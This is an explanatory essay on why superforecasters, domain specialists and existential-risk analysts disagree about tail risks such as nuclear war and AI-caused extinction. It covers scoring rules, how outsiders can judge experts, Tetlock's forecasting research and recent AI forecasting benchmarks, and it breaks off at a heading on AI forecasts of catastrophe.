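# When generalist risk reasoners and domain specialists disagree about tail outcomes

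## Tail outcomes and the three groups who estimate them

People who estimate the chance of a global disaster, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), often disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and practised forecasters estimated such risks. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone who had ranked near the top in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported both figures in a post on the tournament's AI forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much, although the participants had incentives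 to share their best arguments.

Whether 3% and 0.38% are far apart depends on how they are used. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that multiplying each probability by the damage the event would cause gives expected damages about ten times apart. A government that only wants to keep a risk below some ceiling, say 5%, would look at percentage points instead, and both estimates are below that ceiling.

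A tail outcome is one far from the expected outcome, with a low probability and very large harm. Extinction from AI is an example. The word "tail" refers to the thin ends of a probability curve, away from the hump where most results fall. For ordinary predictions, we can find out whom to believe by writing down the forecasts, waiting, and counting how often each forecaster was right. That method doesn't work for tail outcomes, which is why much of the dispute between specialists and generalists persists.

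### Why rare events defeat track records

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Two forecasters might assign the same rare event probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold disagreement. The table shows their Brier scores and their logarithmic scores. A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to the actual outcome, so the best possible logarithmic score is 0 and worse ones are more negative.

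| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, forecast of 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Brier score, forecast of 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast of 1% | −0.0101 | −4.61 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast of 0.01% | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

If the event doesn't happen, as both of them expect, their Brier scores differ by 0.0001. When one person says 70% and another says 60% on a different question, and that event occurs, their scores are 0.09 and 0.16, a difference seven hundred times as large. An overall Brier score therefore mostly reflects accuracy on events of middling probability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right, but is no better than chance on the coin flips, averages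 about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips averages about 0.1, and so looks like the better forecaster.

The Brier score also barely separates the two forecasters in the table when the event does occur. They get 0.98 and very nearly 1, although one thought the disaster a hundred times likelier than the other did. Jewson (2018) objects to the score for this reason in *The problem with the Brier score*. In one of his examples, an event happens once in 1,000 trials, and a forecast of zero beats a forecast of 1 in 400, even though a forecast of zero means the event is impossible. The example doesn't quite prove that the score is defective, because the true figure of 1 in 1,000 would have beaten both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability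 she actually believes. But everyone is probably wrong by some amount about tail outcomes, so how the score ranks wrong answers is what matters.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed logarithmic scoring instead, because it gives sharply different scores to different small probabilities if the event occurs. If the event never occurs, however, the two forecasters' scores differ by a hundredth of a point under that rule too. Asking for a whole probability curve instead of one number would not help either. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that any proper scoring rule can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in the far tail.

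Evidence is missing, and no formula supplies it. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, "You'll never really know who was right." Suppose someone gives the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% an even chance each of being the true figure, and the year 2100 then passes without extinction. Both groups had thought that outcome very likely (97% and 99.62%), so she should now put 50.7% on the superforecasters' figure and 49.3% on the specialists'. Nearly eighty years of waiting will have changed each probability by less than one percentage point, and if extinction had occurred, hardly anyone would be left to make the calculation.

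Forecasts with low probabilities can still be compared if there are enough outcomes to check them against. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) deals with probabilities near 0.1%, but it compares the forecasts across 2,000 to 20,000 separate bins, each with its own yes or no outcome, whereas a forecast about the whole twenty-first century can be checked against only one.

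The same shortage of cases affects calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the things she calls 20% likely happen. Checking this at 1% takes hundreds of forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred of them on unrelated events has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none come true. Superforecasters earned their reputation for calibration in the American intelligence agencies' tournaments. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), these used questions that would resolve soon and that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered this research, and his co-authors expect its benefits to fall toward zero as events get rarer, but when they wrote, nobody had tested how rare the events must be for that to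 happen.

Judging forecasters only by who foresaw a disaster favours those who exaggerate the risk. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added a large constant to the same forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). But when only the highest 5% or so of outcomes were kept, the extremist had the lower error (1.61 against 2.12). The highest estimate therefore looks best after a disaster, just as the lowest does after a long quiet spell, whatever the reasoning behind them.

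Estimates of small probabilities are also unstable when there is no feedback to correct them. Karger and colleagues, in their proposal for logarithmic scoring, note that people tend to ignore a tiny chance until asked about it, then give it too much weight. Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that a reader highlighted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Wording probably affects specialists and superforecasters less, though how much less is a guess.

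### Who makes the estimates

Domain specialists do research or professional work on the hazard itself. A climate scientist or a virologist knows how the hazard works, which steps have to happen before harm follows, and which of those steps are physically doubtful. Colleagues check this knowledge piece by piece through peer review, experiment and observation. They may test whether smoke rises as high as a model predicts, for example, but hardly anyone checks the probability that a specialist assigns to the whole disaster.

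Generalist forecasters estimate probabilities across many subjects and have their forecasts scored against what happens; superforecasters are the best of them. They usually know less about a given hazard than the specialists do. Much of their method starts from base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Four influenza pandemics since 1900 (in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) suggest a chance of about 3% in any one year, an estimate that requires no knowledge of viruses. A base rate is much less informative when the event has never happened. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons, but even if the risk had been 3.8% every year, there would have been a one in twenty chance of going that long without one.

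Existential-risk analysts compare threats to humanity's survival across fields, and usually have no scored forecasting record. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over roughly the next century at 10% from AI and one in six from all causes together. Analysts like Ord know the arguments about dangers that have no precedent or belong to no single discipline. Criticism from other researchers is almost the only check on those arguments.

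On AI, superforecasters estimate lower risk than specialists do, and existential-risk analysts estimate higher risk. If the superforecasters are wrong, it is probably because they relied too much on the past, which provides no base rate for a new cause of death. If the analysts are wrong, it is probably because they spend their careers on worst cases, often having entered the field because those cases worried them, and never have their forecasts scored, which could correct an overestimate. A specialist may be right that a superforecaster's number is too low but wrong that an analyst's is too high, or the reverse, so generalists and specialists have two separate disputes.

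The order of the three groups' estimates also varies by risk. For extinction from nuclear war by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.074%, close to Ord's 0.1% for nuclear existential catastrophe. The tournament's nuclear specialists were well above both, at 0.55%.

### Likelihood, damage and survival

Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. With nuclear war, one can ask how likely a war is, how much smoke, cooling and crop failure it would cause, or whether humanity would survive. An atmospheric physicist specialises in the smoke and cooling, but may know no more than a well-read neighbour about whether a crisis will end in war. Nobody has professional experience with the survival question. A war could be unlikely and still cause severe cooling if it happened, and humanity might survive that cooling.

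Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put part of this into mathematics, in reply to Tetlock. Let K be a threshold of harm, say one million deaths, and P_K the probability that the harm exceeds it. The expected harm from everything above the threshold is

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K upward.

The first term is the probability times the harm at the threshold, and the integral adds the expected harm in excess of it. If the threshold is a million deaths and P_K is 1%, the first term is 10,000 deaths. If the probability of exceeding a toll is inversely proportional to the square of the toll, the integral adds another 10,000. If it is inversely proportional to the toll to the power 1.1, it falls more slowly and the integral adds about 59,000, even with tolls capped at eight billion. Two hazards can thus have the same chance of passing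 a million deaths but expected tolls of 20,000 and 69,000. A forecaster might estimate the 1% very accurately and still not know which expected toll applies.

In the forecasting studies, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million. Extinction, in the XPT, is a fall of the human population to 5,000 people or fewer. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also outcomes that people would survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives as examples a collapse from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Such a regime might kill relatively few people and still qualify. A forecast of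 such a regime would also be very hard to score because, as Greaves points out, an observer living just after the takeover could not be certain that it was permanent.

Ord's 10% refers to existential catastrophe by 2120, while the superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. His figure should be higher even if they agreed about everything, and it is unclear how much of the 26-fold gap the difference in questions explains.

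Separating catastrophe from extinction can also show what the groups disagree about. The AI specialists' median for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction, though only very roughly, because medians do not divide exactly. The result is 25% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters. Their eightfold disagreement about extinction is therefore mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, with little of it about whether the rest would survive.

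Anyone who acts on such figures needs an anchor, the estimate one starts from and then adjusts. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule, but someone still has to choose the weights. It also tends to suggest that the truth lies between the groups, and Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that it may lie outside the range of both. The argument for relying on domain specialists is that only people who understand the mechanism can judge whether the disaster is possible at all. The argument for starting from forecasters with tested records is that they have shown, at least in some areas, that their probabilities correspond to events. The argument for existential-risk analysts is that the worst dangers may have no precedent and no discipline of their own. One can also decline to use anybody's number. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam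 and Cirillo, 2020) recommends this for harms in which a few extreme cases make up most of the total.

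## The case for relying on domain specialists

The main reason to rely on domain specialists is that they can correct a generalist's estimates of the individual steps leading to a catastrophe. Suppose a virus can kill a tenth of humanity only if it spreads fast enough, stays lethal while it spreads, and outpaces the vaccines. A generalist who gives each step a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 2.7% overall. If a virologist convinces her that the second step is closer to 3%, the total drops to 0.27%. She could not have got that correction from a count of past pandemics. Specialists may also know which steps depend on each other.

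Specialists can also tell a good model from a bad one. Two computer models may produce similar curves, and an outsider may not know that one of them rests on an assumption that experiments ruled out years ago. Specialists also check each other's work, so a researcher who publishes a wrong figure for how long a virus survives in air will probably hear about it from someone who has measured it. This argument requires only that a field find its members' mistakes faster than outsiders would, not that individual specialists be especially wise.

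### Choosing between rival experts

Specialists disagree with each other, however, and an outsider who could settle the dispute herself would not need them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
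- other experts' appraisals of the two, including degrees and credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' track records

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because she can't check most of the premises, but she can still watch how the experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as weak evidence, since a well-coached witness can also seem quick and confident.

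Counting heads is tempting too, but it only works if the experts are at least partly independent. Let H be the claim in dispute. The weight of expert X's belief in H is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If expert X would believe hypothesis H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a novice who started at even odds should move to 80%. A second equally reliable, fully independent expert who agrees multiplies the ratio by another 4, which takes her to 94%. But if the second expert would follow X 90% of the time whether H is true or false, his agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.9, or 1, and she stays at 80%. Ten research groups that all use the same smoke estimate in their models are partly in this position. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in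 general. For instance, someone who chooses carefully whom to follow provides some evidence about that person. Still, the number of experts who agree is a poor guide unless one knows how they came to agree.

Credentials have a similar weakness, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts already accept. On experts' interests, Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Individual bias of this kind is fairly easy to spot. Bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because agreement among colleagues is no longer a check. Such a bias might arise because the field competes for funds by overstating its findings. Specialists have divided over nuclear winter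 partly according to who employs them.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check the prediction by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't, and it is reasonable to extend some trust to those she trains. Nobody can usefully check a forecast of human extinction, so specialists' track records concern parts of a catastrophe, such as how a virus spreads or how much light smoke blocks. It is difficult to judge how far the trust they earn on those parts should extend to their forecasts of the whole.

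### Judging outside one's field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, but medical researchers' studies found no such effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgment in another where they lack expertise. Ballantyne holds that expertise requires enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that people who realise they lack either have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defence.

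He considers three defences. A trespasser may say that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, as most scientists would say of astrology. She may say that her own evidence settles the matter, though it would then be odd that the debate continues. Or she may say that her skills transfer. Superforecasters would presumably choose the third defence, because starting from base rates and updating in small steps is supposed to work on any subject.

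Psychologists have found that skills transfer less readily than people expect. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, people who had solved a puzzle failed at another with the same structure, because one was about medicine and the other about warfare. Another study compared how historians and high-school students interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places still beat the students. Similarly, a good generalist facing an unfamiliar hazard will probably retain some skill but remain at a disadvantage to the specialist.

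Unlike Pauling, superforecasters have a scored record across many subjects. Ballantyne's doubts about transfer rest partly on the fact that trespassers usually have no record in the new field. But the superforecasters' record covers questions that resolve soon, so it answers only part of his objection. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. By this standard, a forecaster who has read the specialists' debate closely and can explain where she departs from it has a much better case than one who relies only on the base rate.

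But Ballantyne's argument also limits what specialists can claim. Many important questions are what he calls hybridized, meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether a nuclear war would end civilisation is surely one of them. It involves military planning, fire, atmospheric physics, agriculture, trade and politics, and a physicist who answers it alone is trespassing on most of those subjects. Ballantyne recommends working with people from the other fields, and he also allows experts to make conditional claims. The physicist can say how much cooling will follow if a war puts a given amount of soot into the upper atmosphere. An outsider would need a very good reason to overrule that claim, because it stays within her field, but her probability that civilisation ends doesn't warrant the same deference.

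### Where specialists can learn

Even the right training is of limited use if people never find out about their mistakes. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for observable cues to indicate what will happen, and long practice in that environment with quick, unambiguous feedback.

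Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not meet them. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's early research did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In most professions, people are skilled at some tasks and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Success at one task can make a professional confident at another where she has no skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he could foresee how each would perform, and he still felt this after statistics had shown that the assessments were nearly worthless.

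Applied to a catastrophe estimate, the two conditions give very different results for different parts of it.

| Part of the estimate | Is there a stable pattern to learn? | What feedback do specialists get? |
|---|---|---|
| How much sunlight soot absorbs | Yes | Laboratory measurements that others can repeat |
| How a virus passes between people | Mostly, though people change their behaviour | Experiments, and outbreaks that develop over weeks |
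| How cooling affects harvests | Yes, within the range of past weather | Yearly for ordinary cold, very little for extreme cold |
| Whether a crisis ends in nuclear war | Very little | A few crises, each unlike the others |
| Whether society recovers from a global collapse | Unknown | None |

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, while specialists use explicit models. This difference helps the specialists in the first three rows, where a model can be right even if nobody has trained intuition. But a model also needs a regular system and observations to test it against. No tested model produces a probability for the whole disaster, so a specialist who gives one is relying largely on intuition.

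In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British specialists and 2,086 members of the public to predict the course of the COVID-19 epidemic up to the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Most of the specialists were statisticians, modellers or clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The table gives the median answers to three of the four questions.

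| | Specialists | Public | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |

The specialists did better on all three questions, and also on the fourth, about deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide, although their median was about twice the later estimate. Their smallest advantage was on the total number of deaths, which depended on government policy and public behaviour as well as on the virus. They were also overconfident. When asked for a range with a 75% chance of containing the true number of deaths, only 36% of them gave one that did, compared with 10% of the public. So specialist knowledge helped a good deal here, but the comparison was with the public, who are much easier to beat than superforecasters.

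*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the typical American specialist's forecast of next week's cases was worse than an unskilled baseline in the first five surveys, then better than it in seven of the last eight. Weekly feedback may well have helped the specialists improve. But the method of asking for probabilities also changed between surveys, as did the epidemic, so the improvement isn't clean evidence of learning.

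### Status and accuracy

An outsider who decides to trust specialists will naturally turn to the most eminent ones. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether that is a good idea. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, biosecurity, weeds and frogs. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their workshop's subject, whose answers the organisers already knew. They saw and discussed one another's estimates, then answered again in private.

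People largely agreed about who the best experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.85, even though some participants had only just met. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Correlations between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that higher-status people were more accurate.

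Status probably does help a little, though far less than the participants themselves expected. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, so even a moderate relationship could easily miss significance. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, and one of them, −0.44 in a group of 20, narrowly missed the usual threshold. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar result among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and type of employer made no clear difference, but the 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

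These results are evidence against relying on one famous specialist, not against specialists as a class. Nearly everyone in the workshops had relevant training, and Burgman and colleagues themselves say that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops, and a group's average after discussion was generally at least as accurate as its most respected member had been before it. Another option is Roger Cooke's method, which tests specialists on questions with known answers and weights their opinions by the results.

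Adding non-experts' forecasts to those of experts can also improve the average. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, two-week-ahead forecasts that combined self-described experts and non-experts beat those of either group alone. This may be partly because the combined group was larger, since typically only about eight experts and ten or eleven non-experts took part.

### Does fear come before the knowledge?

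People's existing beliefs influence which field they choose. Someone who is frightened of pandemics is more likely to become a biosecurity researcher than someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, so the field could end up full of worried people even if nothing they learned there changed their minds. Similarly, most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers do not, but this difference doesn't settle whether God exists. Funding may add to the effect, because it is hard to win grants for studying a hazard that looks minor.

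Specialists can reply that they may be afraid because of what they know. A virologist who has watched a virus adapt to a new host has a reason for concern that her neighbour lacks. Many specialists also entered their field for reasons unrelated to the risk, like a chemist who began studying soot because of diesel exhaust. Selection affects generalists too, since a forecaster who becomes convinced that a hazard is grave may leave to work on it, making the remaining forecasters disproportionately unconvinced.

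Goldman's ratio shows how much selection could matter. Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that a hazard is grave, then learns that a randomly chosen specialist is worried about it. If 90% of specialists would worry about a grave hazard and only 10% about a minor one, the ratio is 9, and she should raise her estimate to 50%. If selection means that 60% would worry even about a minor one, the ratio falls to 1.5, and she should raise it only to about 14%. Selection can remove most of the force of the specialists' worry, but it gives her no reason to go below 10%, which people who dismiss a field as self-selected often seem to forget.

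Researchers could learn more about this selection effect by asking people for their estimates before and after training, comparing specialists who joined the field out of fear with those who joined for other reasons, and checking whether specialists lower their estimates when the evidence is reassuring. Selection is a smaller worry for the parts of an estimate that rest on repeatable measurements. A frightened chemist and a complacent one should measure the same absorption in the same soot, and a colleague can repeat the measurement if they don't, but there is no comparable way to check their views on whether society would recover.

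## The case for relying on generalist forecasters with tested records

People who prefer generalist forecasters think the main weakness of specialists' probabilities is that hardly anyone scores them. When a government asks how likely a disaster is, the best evidence that someone can give a good probability is a long record of accurate ones.

The case for relying on forecasters can hold even if the best specialists know more. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run a research consultancy, point out in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that outsiders may find it easier to evaluate forecasters than specialists. A minister who can't tell which virologist is best may be choosing between the best forecaster and an average virologist.

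### Tetlock's experts

Much of the distrust of specialists' forecasts goes back to Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the experts rated how likely each one was. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Other accounts of the study give a total of more than 82,000 forecasts, probably because they count every rating separately.

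*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert's forecasts were only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and were unusually confident, did worse than random guessing. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and often changed direction in their reasoning, beat guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules.

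The "dilettantes" in the main comparison in Tetlock's book were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own areas, as Leech found when he checked the book for Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). People often remember the book as showing that experts know no more about the future than amateurs do, but undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The experts may also not have tried very hard, since they were filling in an anonymous survey with nothing at stake.

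The study is good evidence that extra knowledge soon stops improving forecasts in politics and economics. Gardner and Tetlock estimate that this happens at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. The study is much weaker evidence about soot or viruses, where specialists can learn from repeated measurements.

### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university groups. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world and won every year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the participants made about 199 events over two years.

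The project also tested what makes forecasts better. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that a short online course in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. In all four years, forecasters randomly assigned to teams of roughly 10 to 15 people beat those who worked alone. The more accurate volunteers tended to be open-minded, knowledgeable about politics, and good at inductive reasoning and working with numbers.

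Each year the researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had simply been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the year after they were selected. Some of their continued accuracy may be due to the elite teams, which gave them better colleagues.

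More than half of the improvement in accuracy from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Reducing noise helps whenever errors scatter around the truth, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, such as overlooking a new way for a disaster to happen.

### From a base rate to a forecast

Suppose the question, asked on 1 January, is whether the prime minister of a coalition government will leave office by the end of the year. A forecaster might proceed like this:

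1. She starts from a base rate. Of 40 similar prime ministers, ten left office within a year, so she begins at 25%. Another comparison group might give 15%, which is why the project's training told people to consider several.
2. She adjusts for the case. One of the coalition parties has threatened to quit, and she thinks such threats are twice as common in years when a prime minister falls as in years when one survives. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, or 40%.
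3. She updates. By the end of April the party has voted for the budget, which she thinks cancels out the threat. Four months have also passed safely, and the base rate for the remaining eight is about 17%, so she moves to 17%.
4. Her team averages its forecasts. Her four teammates say 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and the average of all five is 18.4%.

If the prime minister survives the year, the team's average forecast gets a Brier score of 0.034, while the five members' scores average 0.038. With squared errors, the average forecast always beats the members' average score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, here 0.004. It can still score worse than the best member, who said 10% and scores 0.01.

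The project's statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then often moved the combined forecast further from 50%, a step they called extremizing. If several people lean the same way for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them. One way to extremize is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

The same extremizing rule turns 3% into 0.1%, so applying a tournament-winning formula to a tail outcome could cut the estimated risk thirtyfold without any new evidence. Mellers and colleagues warn that too much extremizing may be harmful when a few huge events dominate and the historical record is "deceptively calm". Superforecasters in teams needed no extremizing, because they had already shared what they knew.

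### Did they beat the specialists?

According to a popular claim, superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. Leech and Yagudin's 2022 review linked the claim to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts with the analysts' prediction market, where they traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. The project's error score was about 35% lower (0.15 against 0.23).

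Much of that gap may have come from how each side combined its forecasts. The project's method gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, while the analysts' market did neither. When both sides used a prediction market, the amateurs' advantage shrank to about 10% and was not statistically significant. The simple average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

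The labels were also wrong. After questions from readers, a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the paper had no separate group of superforecasters. The analysts were not necessarily forecasting in their own fields either. One commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble.

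After reviewing every study they could find, Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that practised forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found very few studies that compared forecasters with specialists. In the best of these, on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average specialist. Specialists who were also experienced forecasters did best. The specialists had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

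The record in individual cases is mixed. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beat a panel of specialists at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But they didn't give a Russian invasion of Ukraine more than a 50% chance until mid-February 2022, after American intelligence had called the risk "very high".

Leech and Yagudin estimated in 2023 that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over specialists without training in probability. It is unknown whether the best forecasters also beat the best specialists. Brier scores are so uninformative about rare events that even a 10% advantage would be weak grounds for preferring superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

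### The limits of the record

The events in IARPA's tournament typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. A forecaster could look up how often governments release such prisoners, and could assume that Turkey would work in much the same way a few months later. A forecaster estimating the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 can't look up how often such events happen, or assume that the world will work in much the same way until then.

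Gardner and Tetlock themselves stress the limits of forecasting. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, but beyond about a week their forecasts are no better than a coin toss. A tournament can test forecasters only on questions that somebody thought to ask, and Gardner and Tetlock knew of nobody who had predicted any of the three biggest events of early 2011: the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and the killing of Osama bin Laden.

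Defenders of forecasters can reply that nobody has a scored record on distant catastrophes, so a record on near-term events is better than none. The habits behind that record, such as looking for precedents and admitting uncertainty, could well help with longer-range questions too.

### AI systems catch up

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, combines questions about data such as share prices with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company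 Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. The company also complained that many of the questions were easy to settle from databases, unlike the problems its clients bring. AI systems might also be copying market prices, since the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

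The complaint about the old baseline is fair. The institute had listed it as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The copying of market prices is a weaker objection to parity. In *The copier line* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, although it and Cassi's system came close.

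Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, though humans still took the top four individual places. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in earlier contests, but by then that lead had almost disappeared.

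In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, credits much of AI's success in forecasting to base rates. A year earlier, he had doubted that AI could compete. He writes that an AI model can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can look up precedents for parts of a question where a human would have to rely on judgment.

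### AI forecasts of catastrophe

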